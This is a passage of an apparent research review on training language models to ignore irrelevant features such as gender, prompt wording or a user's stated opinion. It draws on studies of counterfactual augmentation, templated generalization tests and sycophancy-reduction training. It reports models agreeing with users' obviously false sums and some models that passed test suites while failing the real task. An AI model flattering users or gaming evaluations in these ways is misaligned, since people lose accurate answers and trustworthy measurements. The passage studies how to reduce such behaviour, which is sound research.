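Qian and colleagues trained a language model from scratch on text produced by the rewriter. On one templated bias test, the share of comparisons that showed a significant difference fell from 40.6% to 35.7% for gender but rose from 36.4% to 41.7% for age. They also fine-tuned an existing model, RoBERTa, on rewritten examples from five language tasks. The share of its predictions that changed after a demographic rewrite fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, with little loss of accuracy. Because the same rewriter produced both the training examples and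 the test, the fine-tuning result is weak evidence about identities that the rewriter handles badly or never changes.

Tokpo and Calders trained a gender-rewriting model without human rewrites. They started with dictionary swaps, used one language model to detect words that looked out of place and another to replace them, and discarded any text that still read as the original gender. They then trained the rewriter on the corrected pairs, and it learned to handle names and pronouns missing from the dictionary.

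The rewriter produced better text than the dictionary, but it didn't always reduce bias more. On biographies, the difference between men and women in how often a classifier gave a correct positive answer fell from 0.105 to 0.043 with the rewriter and to 0.045 with the dictionary. On toxic comments, where the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the bias in the data, it fell from 0.940 to 0.039 with the rewriter and to 0.021 with the dictionary. The rewriter also made unwanted changes, such as turning a bachelor's degree in nursing into a master's. Such changes could be serious in augmentation, because the copy keeps the original answer even if the rewriter has changed something relevant to it.

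Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, kept the dictionary, so the fillers are almost unchanged, but varied the sentence frames around them. After an ordinary gender swap, Llama 3 8B rephrases each sentence to add context. The method then drops the 30% of sentences whose meaning is most uncertain under the smaller model being trained.

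| Training of BERT | Stereotype score (50 is ideal) | Preference for meaningful text (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 59.95 | 79.87 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.55 | 68.41 |
| Context-aware augmentation | 57.75 | 78.67 |

The richer sentences mainly helped language quality, avoiding most of the damage that ordinary augmentation had done to the model's ability to tell meaningful text from nonsense. They reduced bias only slightly more than ordinary augmentation did, and on a second bias test with GPT-2, ordinary augmentation came slightly closer to the ideal score. Parihar and colleagues studied only binary gender and did not test held-out terms.

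The biography experiment by Avitan and colleagues goes furthest beyond listed words. Their program converts a biography into a vector, shifts the vector from the male region towards the female region or vice versa, and turns the result back into text. The new text can differ from the original in any way that the model associates with gender. This comes closer to the demanding definition of invariance from the first section than a word swap does. With the best version of these copies in the training data, the gender difference fell from 14.3 points to 10.6. Removing overt signs of gender reduced it to 11.2.

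The copies also contain the model's stereotypes. In one example, a male lawyer became a woman who practiced family law, and the program often replaced "Dr." with "Ms." when it made male doctors female. Training on such copies could teach a classifier to ignore these associations, as intended. But when the rewrite changes evidence of someone's profession, the old label no longer fits the text.

### From gender to race and religion

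If a language model had one general tendency to stereotype, training it to ignore gender might also make it fairer about race and religion. Testing this requires leaving race and religion out of that training and then measuring the model's bias about them.

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, asked whether augmentation works at all for race and religion when it uses word lists made for those attributes. They trained separate models on Wikipedia text with gendered, racial or religious words swapped, and tested each model on the attribute whose words had been swapped. The stereotype scores below are from StereoSet, a test in which models choose between ways to complete a sentence.

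| Attribute | BERT before | BERT after | GPT-2 before | GPT-2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60.3 | 59.6 | 62.7 | 64.0 |
| Race | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.9 | 57.3 |
| Religion | 59.7 | 58.4 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Most of these changes are small, and two go the wrong way. On another test, GPT-2's score for religion fell from 62.9 to 51.4, but that test has only 105 examples about religion. Later results for race and religion are also weak. *Multiple-Debias* (2026) found that augmentation for race left multilingual BERT worse than no treatment. *GRADIEND* found no method that gave a statistically significant improvement for race or religion on a test of sentence representations. If training directly on an attribute has so little effect, a model has little to transfer to another attribute.

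Studies that measured untrained attributes report conflicting results. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) debiased BERT-type models on gender and race alone and reported shifts on religion, nationality, physical appearance and socioeconomic status, which it interprets as partial generalization. A general shift away from stereotyped sentences could produce the same pattern without any invariance. The overall score of the smallest model, TinyBERT, fell from 58.2 to 46.2, where scores below 50 indicate a preference for anti-stereotypes.

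Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found that reducing one bias often made others worse or left the model less coherent. They tested ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on gender, race, religion and profession. They attribute the side effects to models storing these concepts in overlapping ways, so that a change aimed at one disturbs the others. Their four methods edit weights, alter activations or add instructions to the prompt. None trains on altered copies of text, as augmentation does, so augmentation may have different side effects.

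The most encouraging result comes from a different kind of training. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) taught models a procedure drawn from research on human prejudice. In one version, the model identifies the stereotype in a statement, considers why it may be wrong, and replaces it with a fairer interpretation. They fine-tuned on 500 such examples and 100 general ones, and also had the model use the procedure to revise its own answers. Bias on attributes outside the training examples fell by up to 14.8 percentage points.

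That figure is the best case, and fine-tuning may account for only part of it. In the main tests on models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning alone gave modest reductions and revision gave much larger ones. A prompt that asks for revision can apply to any attribute, whether or not the weights contain a general rule. Still, the instruction "identify the stereotype" makes sense for religion even if every example was about gender, whereas a swap of "he" and "she" contains nothing about religion.

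### Are the associations gone or only hidden?

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that two popular methods for debiasing word embeddings cover up gender associations without removing them. One method removes each neutral word's component along the direction from "she" to "he". The other trains new embeddings that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can then drop. Both methods worked well by the usual measure, a word's distance from explicitly gendered words.

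The neutral words, however, mostly kept their positions relative to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender bias and clustered them into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time for the first method and 85.6% for the second, compared with almost 100% before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words could identify the original gender association of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy for the first method and 97% for the second. A résumé classifier built on these embeddings could therefore learn to favor men through words that never mention gender.

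Neither method was data augmentation, and the experiments used fixed word vectors, so the percentages don't apply to language models. But the argument applies to any training that compares only listed words. For example, a pairing loss on "he" and "she" doesn't train a model to separate "nurse" from "receptionist".

One possible reply is to use iterative nullspace projection, one of the methods in the survey by Meade and colleagues. It trains a classifier to find gender in a model's representations, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats. On a test of how strongly BERT's representations link gender with concepts such as career and family, projection reduced the average effect from 0.62 to 0.20, while augmentation raised it to 0.72. Projection also made BERT noticeably worse at predicting text, and when the researchers applied it to race, the measured effect for race increased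 slightly.

Another reply is that invariance concerns what a model does with information, and a model can represent gender without letting it affect the answer. A hiring model may even need to recognize gendered words to write a grammatical letter. This is a fair objection to treating every recoverable association as a failure, but the developer still has to test the model's behavior on text with no listed words. The biography classifiers were tested this way, and the hidden associations did affect their answers. Goldberg also worked on that later study, in which generated copies reduced the gender difference by about a quarter.

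## New phrasings: controlled tests with templated language data

A model that handles a new word in a familiar sentence may still fail when the rest of the sentence changes. To test this, researchers must control exactly what the training and test sentences have in common. The first careful experiments, from 2019 to 2023, used BERT, a small language model by today's standards. Most taught a rule of grammar, arithmetic or content moderation, and only some taught an invariance, but they all test whether the model learned more than its templates.

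### Sentence structure, verbs and numbers

*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Other researchers had recently proposed diagnosing a model's failures on this task by training it on some examples of the kind it got wrong. If it then got similar examples right, its original training data had presumably lacked such examples. Rozen and colleagues objected that the model might only have learned the peculiarities of the new examples.

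The researchers built templates from real sentences. They kept the words that mattered to the rule, replaced at least four other parts with blanks, and paid crowdworkers to write six fillers for each blank. Combining the fillers gave hundreds of sentences per template. For one rule, 28 templates yielded about 91,000 examples, and for another, 30 templates yielded about 602,000.

One rule concerned the two ways of describing a transfer in English, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". If some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land, it follows that they have promised to lend some of their land to Italy, but not that they have promised to lend Italy. Before the extra training, BERT nearly always answered that the conclusion followed, probably because it shared so many words with the premise, so it was right on 99.9% of the valid inferences and 2.3% of the invalid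 ones. After training on 4,000 templated examples, it was right on about 90% of the invalid ones.

Rozen and colleagues then varied one thing at a time. They called a sentence simple if it had fewer than 16 words and its verb was near the top of the grammatical structure, and complex if it had more than 25 words and a deeply nested verb. On complex test sentences, a model trained on simple sentences did worse than one trained on complex sentences. Models did well on simple test sentences whatever the training data. Changing the verb to one the model had not seen in training made little difference.

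The pattern was reversed for number comparisons, such as recognizing that "My marriage, despite much frustration, lasted more than 7 years" implies that it lasted more than 2 years and contradicts the claim that it lasted less than 5. Sentence structure hardly mattered. After 3,000 training examples, accuracy differed by at most 3.2 percentage points between test sentences simpler than those in training and test sentences more complex than them. But a model trained on numbers from 30 to 49 was still below 70% accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299 after 20,000 examples, and it had stopped improving. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it had mostly memorized pairs of numbers.

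An ordinary held-out test earlier in the same paper had missed this weakness. After 100,000 training examples, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on templates kept out of training, but the test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers. A developer who saw only that result would have concluded that the model could compare numbers.

The kind of variety a model needs depends on the rule it is learning. To apply the rule about transfers, it has to identify which phrase names the recipient, which depends on the sentence's structure. To compare numbers, it needs only a short phrase such as "more than 7", but it has to handle whatever number appears there. By the same reasoning, a model that should ignore users' opinions probably needs to see opinions expressed in many ways, which a single sycophancy template can't provide.

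### Leaving out whole kinds of test

Rozen and colleagues chose their own dimensions to vary. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, developed a more systematic method, using the test suites that Ribeiro and colleagues had published for sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. Each suite tests many specific behaviors, called functions. One function in the sentiment suite is keeping the same prediction when "Christian" is changed to "Buddhist" in a sentence. Related functions form a class, such as fairness or negation.

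The suites also contain three types of test. The first type specifies the right answer. Invariance tests require only that the answer stay the same after an irrelevant change, and directional tests require that it move in a specified direction, or at least not move in the opposite one.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a model on ordinary data for the task, and measure its accuracy on ordinary examples and its pass rate on the suite. This is the baseline.
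2. Train on suite cases from every function, and test on other cases of the same functions.
3. Remove one function from the training data, train again, and test on the removed function. Repeat this for every function and average the pass rates.
4. Do the same with whole classes of function, and then with the three types of test.

To summarize each result, Luz de Araujo and Roth combine the average pass rate on the suite, s, with the accuracy on ordinary data, a, in a harmonic mean:

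G = 2sa/(s + a).

This score is low if either part is low, so a model that passes the suite but fails at its actual task can't score well. The scores below are percentages. Each one except the baseline is an average over 24 combinations of training method and data mix.

| Left out of suite training | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no suite training | 72.94 | 74.70 | 67.58 |
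| Nothing | 89.88 | 88.94 | 63.27 |
| One function | 85.97 | 75.04 | 49.23 |
| One class of functions | 78.15 | 72.22 | 46.66 |
| One type of test | 69.54 | 71.55 | 43.46 |

In every task, the score falls as the test moves farther from the training data. For sentiment, most of the improvement carries over to unseen functions and some of it to unseen classes, but the score on an unseen type of test is below the baseline. For paraphrase detection, suite training appears to add 14 points when training and testing share the same functions, but the gain is 0.3 points when the tested function is left out of training. A developer who tested only on new cases of trained functions would have greatly overestimated what the model had learned.

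In the paraphrase suite, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. A model trained only on the first kind of pair can learn that swapping the names never changes the question's meaning. That shortcut works for any new names in the dating template but fails on every pair in the lying template. In such cases, leaving the whole class out of training can give better results than leaving out one function, because the model never sees the template that teaches the shortcut.

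### Passing the tests and failing at the task

The low reading scores in the table come largely from models that lost most of their ability to answer ordinary questions. The reading-comprehension model answered 84.58% of these questions exactly right before suite training, but only 3.82% after a second round of ordinary fine-tuning on suite data alone. It still passed most of the suite.

Luz de Araujo and Roth found that some of these models answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. They gave the same kinds of answer on invariance tests, where such answers score well because a typo in the question can't change the answer of a model that always gives the first word. The same models were nearly perfect on tests with a specified answer, so they had learned to treat those inputs differently from the others.

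The sentiment model behaved similarly after suite training with only invariance and directional tests. It labeled 95% of ordinary movie reviews negative, though only 47% were. On the suite's tests with a specified answer, it labeled 0.3% negative, though 43% were. The researchers trained it on the invariance tests with a kind of pairing loss, which a constant answer satisfies perfectly. Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier also trained on labeled comments, so a constant answer would have increased its loss.

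Mixing ordinary data into the suite training prevented the collapse. The model's reading accuracy was 85.45% when it trained on both kinds of data from the start, and 83.41% when it trained on ordinary data first and then on the mixture. Freezing the model's features and training only the final layer on suite data alone also prevented the collapse, with an accuracy of 84.05%. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' findings on images.

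Ordinary data preserved the model's skill at the task, but did not make it generalize much better to kinds of question that the suite didn't contain. With an unseen class of functions, the two mixtures scored 64.40 and 63.54 in reading comprehension, below the baseline of 67.58. None of the 24 combinations significantly improved on the baseline in this setting.

### Odd spellings and hate speech

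Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) had earlier applied a similar design to hate speech detection in *Checking HATECHECK*. HateCheck is a suite of 3,728 short cases covering 29 functions and seven protected groups. Many cases come from templates such as "I hate [IDENTITY]" and "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", the second of which is not hateful. The researchers trained BERT on labeled tweets and then on HateCheck, each time leaving out a group, a function or a class of functions.

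Training on HateCheck improved accuracy most on held-out groups and somewhat less on held-out functions. Accuracy on held-out classes fell slightly, though the change was not statistically significant. The model therefore generalized better to new fillers than to new frames. Garg and colleagues found weaker generalization to held-out identity terms, perhaps because BERT, unlike their model, had already learned in pretraining that these words have similar uses. The tasks also differ, since HateCheck trains a model to recognize an attack on any group, while theirs was to ignore which group a comment mentions.

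Performance on real tweets got worse. One harmless tweet asked for a "s c h o l a r s h i p". The model gave it a 98% chance of being harmless before training on HateCheck and a 1% chance afterwards. HateCheck includes misspelled and spaced-out sentences to test whether a classifier still detects hate speech written this way, so all of them are hateful, and the model apparently learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of hate.

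This design is reasonable for a test but bad for training data. Adding harmless sentences with the same misspellings would have removed the cue. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest training on invariance tests, a related remedy, but did not try it in this study.

### Bias scores change with the wording of the test

The wording of a template also affects measurements of bias, so a developer can misjudge a fix even if the training worked. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from published bias tests by hand. They changed the tense or punctuation, switched between active and passive, or added words that left the content much the same. They kept the fillers the same, and a small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions.

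The sentiment test used seven templates from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's corpus and 40 rewordings of them. On six of the seven originals, the model was significantly more likely to rate a sentence as positive if it was about a man. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings gave a different result from the original template. In nine, a significant bias towards men disappeared, in one it reversed, and in three a bias appeared where the original had shown none.

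The largest changes came from a test in which a model fills in a missing word. The researchers counted how many positive traits the model linked more strongly with male words than with female ones.

| Template | Positive traits linked more with men |
|---|---|
| [PERSON] is [TRAIT]. | 21.7% |
| [PERSON] was [TRAIT]. | 66.5% |
| [PERSON] can be described as [TRAIT]. | 6.1% |

The average score over the rewordings differed from the original score by −81% to +162%, depending on the task and the measure. Some of the edits are not exact paraphrases, and a change of tense can alter what a sentence implies. But a model that ignored gender would show no significant gap under any of these wordings. A developer who measures bias with one template before and after a fix may learn little about the same bias in other sentences.

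More recent studies find that chat models are also sensitive to wording, but that averages are steadier than individual answers. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on a set of statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, at least one wording changed the model's choice. Some of this variation was random, since models can answer identical prompts differently. On a subset, three different wordings changed 10.5% of the choices, while repeating the same prompt three times changed 6.3%, so randomness may account for more than half of the apparent effect. Each model's overall bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

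*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found a similar pattern in five reward models, which score answers during preference tuning. Switching templates changed between 13% and 23% of their individual choices between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped answer. Their average scores for gender, profession and race nearly always leaned the same way as before, but the overall score for anti-stereotyped answers changed sign in two models. If a reward model's preferences depend on wording, training with it could pass that dependence on to the chat model.

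A developer might also train a model on a published bias test, so that it looks unbiased only under the test's exact wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checked for this in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The model had a near-zero score for social bias because it rated the residents of almost every place at about 5 out of 9.9 for intelligence, morality and attractiveness. The researchers reworded the introduction, paraphrased the topics, used a coarser scale and reversed the scale, and tested 500 locations with each version. Bias was no weaker under the original wording than under the others, and the ratings stayed close together in every version that used the fine scale.

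These results are more stable than those of the small models in Seshadri and colleagues' study. But the small differences that remained were also consistent. Places with higher infant mortality still tended to get lower intelligence ratings in every version except the reversed scale with place names. The model's low bias score was not limited to one template, but it hid this pattern.

### Training current models on one phrasing

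Earlier experiments suggested that training on a single phrasing would make a model perform worse on others. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned by reinforcement learning to tidy a kitchen in a text game. It succeeded 90% of the time with the prompt format used in training and 72% to 79% of the time with three other formats.

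Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, found that the opposite can happen. Choi trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using 10,000 examples with the same instruction. The test used ten paraphrases of the instruction that did not appear in training. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of the ranking score across the paraphrases, so lower is better. Choi ran the experiment once with a short instruction and once with a longer one that defined relevance in detail.

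| Model size | Before training | After short instruction | After detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| 4 billion | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| 8 billion | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |

In the two smaller models, training on one phrasing reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71%. The smallest model had done very badly with some paraphrases, and learning the task raised its score on all of them. The largest model was already fairly stable before training. Neither of the two instructions produced a change statistically distinguishable from zero in that model, but the difference between them is reliable. A third instruction gave almost the same result as the detailed one. Gemma 2 9B showed a weaker difference in the same direction, and Mistral 7B showed none. In the Qwen models, greater size therefore solved much of the original problem, and the choice of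 training phrase then became more noticeable.

Training on several phrasings can help more than training on one. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five reasoning and reading tasks, then tested it on prompts held out of training. Before fine-tuning, its average accuracy was 61.2%, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points across prompts. Training on one human-written prompt raised accuracy to 81.9% and reduced the standard deviation to 4.8 points. Training on a changing selection of generated prompts resulted in 87.6% accuracy and a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

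All these paraphrases were new to the models, and the fine-tuning had not tied them to anything in particular. A harder case is a frame that the training data has tied to something else. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, using a different sentence structure for each kind of fact. They then tested the models on rewordings and on facts placed in a structure that belonged to another subject.

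| Model size | Same structure | Paraphrase | Structure from another subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Larger models handled paraphrases much better, but the largest did no better than the smallest when the structure came from another subject. Replacing key words with their opposites barely affected accuracy as long as the structure stayed the same. The design encouraged this reliance on structure, because the subject and the structure were deliberately the only clues to which fact was being requested. Still, templated training data often has the same flaw by accident. If every example about religion uses one frame and every example about age uses another, a good score on neutral paraphrases won't show whether the model has tied each lesson to its frame.

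### When a model ignores the instruction

A model can also handle paraphrases well because it has learned to ignore the instruction. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt named the four moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The Qwen model solved 98% of test puzzles in this format, but none when the prompt replaced those names with the numbers 1 to 4, letters or symbols.

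To find out why, the researchers kept a prompt with renamed moves but scored the answers as if the old names still applied, and the success rate was 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it kept using the old names because the instructions had never varied in training.

Such a model might have done well on a test like Choi's, where the judgment and the two labels are the same in every paraphrase. Stable answers across wordings are therefore ambiguous evidence of understanding. A better test includes both rewordings that should not change the answer and changes to the instruction that should. The same applies to tests of a taught invariance.

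Lin and colleagues fixed the problem by naming the moves with random words and explaining the names in each prompt. The Qwen model then solved 84% to 92% of puzzles with the unseen names, and 91% in the original format. It now solved none when scored by the old names, as it should. The examples differed in what the instruction required, not just in surface form, and the model had to use the instruction to get the answer right. Reinforcement learning without the varied names gave 55% to 76% on the same tests.

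Varied instructions helped little, however, when the numbers in a problem were new. In a card game where players combine four numbers to make 24, the researchers tested the models on numbers from 14 to 19, which never appeared in training. The Qwen model solved 2% of these problems after training on answers alone and 3% after training with varied instructions as well. Adding worked solutions to the training data raised this to 80%, or 84% when the instructions were also varied. The Llama model's results were nearly the same. The difficulty with new number ranges that Rozen and colleagues found in BERT thus persisted in far larger models, but training on worked solutions mostly removed it.

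These experiments covered only two games, and Lin and colleagues chose which version of each model to report partly by its results on these tests, which makes all the methods look somewhat better. But *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) found a similar benefit from written reasoning. It trained models to detect when an AI judge's verdict was biased, for example by the length of an answer. A detector trained only on labels was accurate on the original test format, but its accuracy on length bias fell to zero when the format changed, because it had relied on the layout of the options. A detector trained to explain its reasoning generalized better, though part of the difference may be due to the label-only detector's different kind of output layer.

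## Templated data against sycophancy

Sycophancy is a clear case for teaching an invariance, because a user's opinion of a claim doesn't affect whether the claim is true. Wei and colleagues tried to teach models to ignore that opinion when judging claims, using 100,000 examples built from a single template, and tested them on questions that differed from the training data to varying degrees.

The researchers first measured sycophancy in PaLM, a family of Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters, and in Flan-PaLM, the versions trained to follow instructions. One test used survey questions with no agreed answer, on politics, philosophy and language-processing research. Each prompt revealed the user's view, and they counted how often the model chose the matching option. The rate was 19.8% higher in the 62-billion-parameter PaLM than in the 8-billion-parameter one, and instruction training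 raised it by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

The other test used 2,500 clearly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, made by multiplying the true total by a random number between 100,000 and a million. When the prompt contained no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest disagreed with these sums almost every time. When a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor agreed with the sum, all the models tended to agree as well.

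### One template, 17 data sets

In the training template, a user gives their name and age and says they are a professor with a PhD in linguistics. The user then agrees or disagrees with a claim and asks whether the model agrees. The model chooses between two lettered options, "Agree" and "Disagree".

The claims came from 17 public data sets for tasks such as judging sentiment, spotting paraphrases and detecting irony. These data sets pair a text with a label, so a program can turn each pair into a true claim ("this movie is great" is positive sentiment) or a false one (the same text is not positive sentiment). Wei and colleagues drew 100,000 candidate examples from about 1.7 million pairs. The program filled the template's other blanks by choosing at random from 10,000 names, ages from 30 to 90 and ten universities. It also chose at random whether the user agreed with the claim and which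 option came first.

The data set therefore has an enormous number of fillers, but they all sit in one frame.

The researchers mixed this data with ordinary instruction-following examples at a ratio of 5 to 1 and trained for 1,000 steps, which took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model. The best ratio depended on the test. In the larger models, a mixture with 16% generated data was enough to change the answers on false sums, but answers to the opinion questions improved most when the share rose above 66%. Leaving out the ordinary examples worsened the results on false sums. Training beyond 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again on the opinion questions.

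### Why the model has to know the answer

Before training, Wei and colleagues removed the user's biography and opinion from each example and asked the model about the claim alone. They then discarded every example the model answered incorrectly, so each model trained on its own subset of the 100,000 examples.

Suppose the model can judge a share p of the claims and has to guess the rest. If it answers according to the truth of the claim, it is right on p + (1 − p)/2 of the examples. If it follows the user, always agrees, always disagrees or guesses, it is right on half of them. The advantage of the intended rule is therefore p/2. When p is zero, all five rules do equally well, and the training data doesn't favor the intended one. The model then minimizes its loss by giving both options equal probability whatever the user says, which makes its answers invariant to the user's opinion but useless.

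The results fit this explanation. After training without the filter, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM behaved erratically on false sums, but it was almost perfect when the researchers removed every claim it had misjudged. The 8-billion-parameter model did badly however strictly they filtered, and ended up agreeing with the false sums every time. It had scored close to chance on the bare claims, so it had probably judged most of the claims that passed its filter correctly by luck, and p stayed near zero.

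### How far the fix reached

After training, the three larger models rejected the false sums almost every time, even when the user agreed with them, although the training data contained no mathematics. On the opinion questions, all four models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. When the researchers removed the user's biography from these questions, the models showed no strong preference for the options that would have matched it, before or after training. The reduction therefore came from a weaker response to the user rather than from new views on the questions. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by between −1.6% and +0.6%.

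The prompts with false sums resemble the training prompts more closely than the change of subject suggests. Both kinds open with a greeting, a name and a professorship. In both, the user takes a position on a claim, the prompt repeats the claim, and the model chooses between "Agree" and "Disagree". A sum replaces the claim about a movie review, so the evaluation mainly tests whether the training carries over to new content in a similar template.

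Wei and colleagues discuss this in an appendix. Their template roughly follows the format of the survey questions about language processing and also resembles the false sums, and the improvements were largest on these two tests. The philosophy and politics questions differ more from the template in format, and the improvements on them were smaller. None of the three surveys has right answers, so that can't explain the difference between their results, but their subjects differ as well as their formats. The pattern resembles the HateCheck results in the previous section, where a model generalized better to new groups than to new kinds of sentence.

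Another weakness of the false-sum test is that the right answer is always "disagree", so a model that rejected every sum would get a perfect score. Half of the claims generated for training were true, which should discourage a general habit of disagreeing, but only a test with true sums could rule it out. The researchers tried one and found that the models, especially small ones, couldn't reliably recognize true sums even with no opinion in the prompt. It is harder to see that 49 + 48 is 97 than to see that it is not 2 million. The near-perfect scores are good evidence that a user's agreement no longer sways these models towards an obvious falsehood in this format, but much weaker evidence that the models now judge each claim on its merits.

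### Two forms of consistency training

The method above needs a labeled answer for every claim, whereas consistency training uses the model's own answer to the plain question as the target. Developers can train the model to match either its outputs or its internal activations on the plain question.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to respond to a question the same way with or without a hint. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is (B)" to each question, choosing the option at random, and used the model's whole response to the question without the hint as the training target. Half of these responses included step-by-step reasoning.

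If that response consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁, y₂, …, the loss is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | hinted question, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to its original response despite the hint. The hinted option is chosen at random, so it is sometimes correct and carries no information about the answer. If every hint were wrong, the model could do well by avoiding whichever option the user named.

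Irpan and colleagues matched activations at every layer, but only over the longest identical stretch of text at the end of the two prompts. If the hint comes first, this stretch contains the question and the options.

A language model reads from left to right, so a hint can affect only the activations that come after it. This training therefore mostly teaches the model to read a question as if no hint had come before it. That may help explain why, in the experiment by Gupta, Zhang and Jin described earlier, activation training lost most of its effect when the hint came after the options.

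Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations would help. As Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, processed the hinted prompt, they replaced its activations at every layer with those from the unhinted prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying only one layer gave 65%. Training the model to produce such activations itself raised the rate to 64%, about two fifths of the gain from copying every layer.

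### From one cue to eight others

Chua and colleagues trained on one cue, the user's suggested answer, and tested on that cue and eight others. The test questions came from data sets not used in training. For most cues, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with the cue than without it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, they measured how often the model changed its answer. They gave a control model the same amount of extra training on its own responses to questions without cues.

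| Cue | Before (%) | Control (%) | Consistency training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares that mark the answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
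| Bets judged by how they turned out | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The average for untrained cues fell by 37%. The control's average fell by 12%, so extra training alone accounts for about a third of the drop. Much of the remaining improvement is on cues that have little in common with a user's opinion. For example, the effect of black squares, a meaningless pattern in the examples, fell by more than half.

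A cue's similarity to the training cue did not reliably predict how much the model improved on it. A planted wrong answer is much like a suggested one, but its effect fell only from 33% to 25%. The two worst results have plausible explanations. An argument for a wrong answer gives the model flawed reasoning to copy, whereas most of the other cues only draw it towards an option. The order of two answers adds no text that a model could learn to ignore. Two answers also always come in some order, so there is no neutral version and this method could not target the effect directly.

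Varying the wording and position of the trained cue roughly tripled the benefit for untrained cues. The main training data used 64 paraphrases of the hint, a negative version ("I don't think the answer is…") and several positions in the prompt. When Chua and colleagues used a single version instead, the effect of the untrained cues fell by only 20%. Subtracting the control's 12% leaves a reduction of about 8 points for the single version, compared with 25 for the varied one. The number of examples mattered much less. With 2,000 consistency examples instead of 10,000, making up only 2% of the training mixture, the reduction was still 34%.

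The model learned to ignore hints about the answer, but this did not make it less sensitive to the wording of the question. The researchers asked it ten rewordings of each question and measured the spread of its answers in bits, where zero means the same answer every time. The spread was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 afterwards, the same as for the control. GPT-4, a stronger model, had a spread of 0.76, so there was room to improve.

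### Newer models and a cue that survives

Irpan and colleagues repeated the suggested-answer experiment with newer models. They trained on science and reasoning questions and tested on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, using the same kind of hint. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before (%) | Matching outputs (%) | Matching activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
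| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

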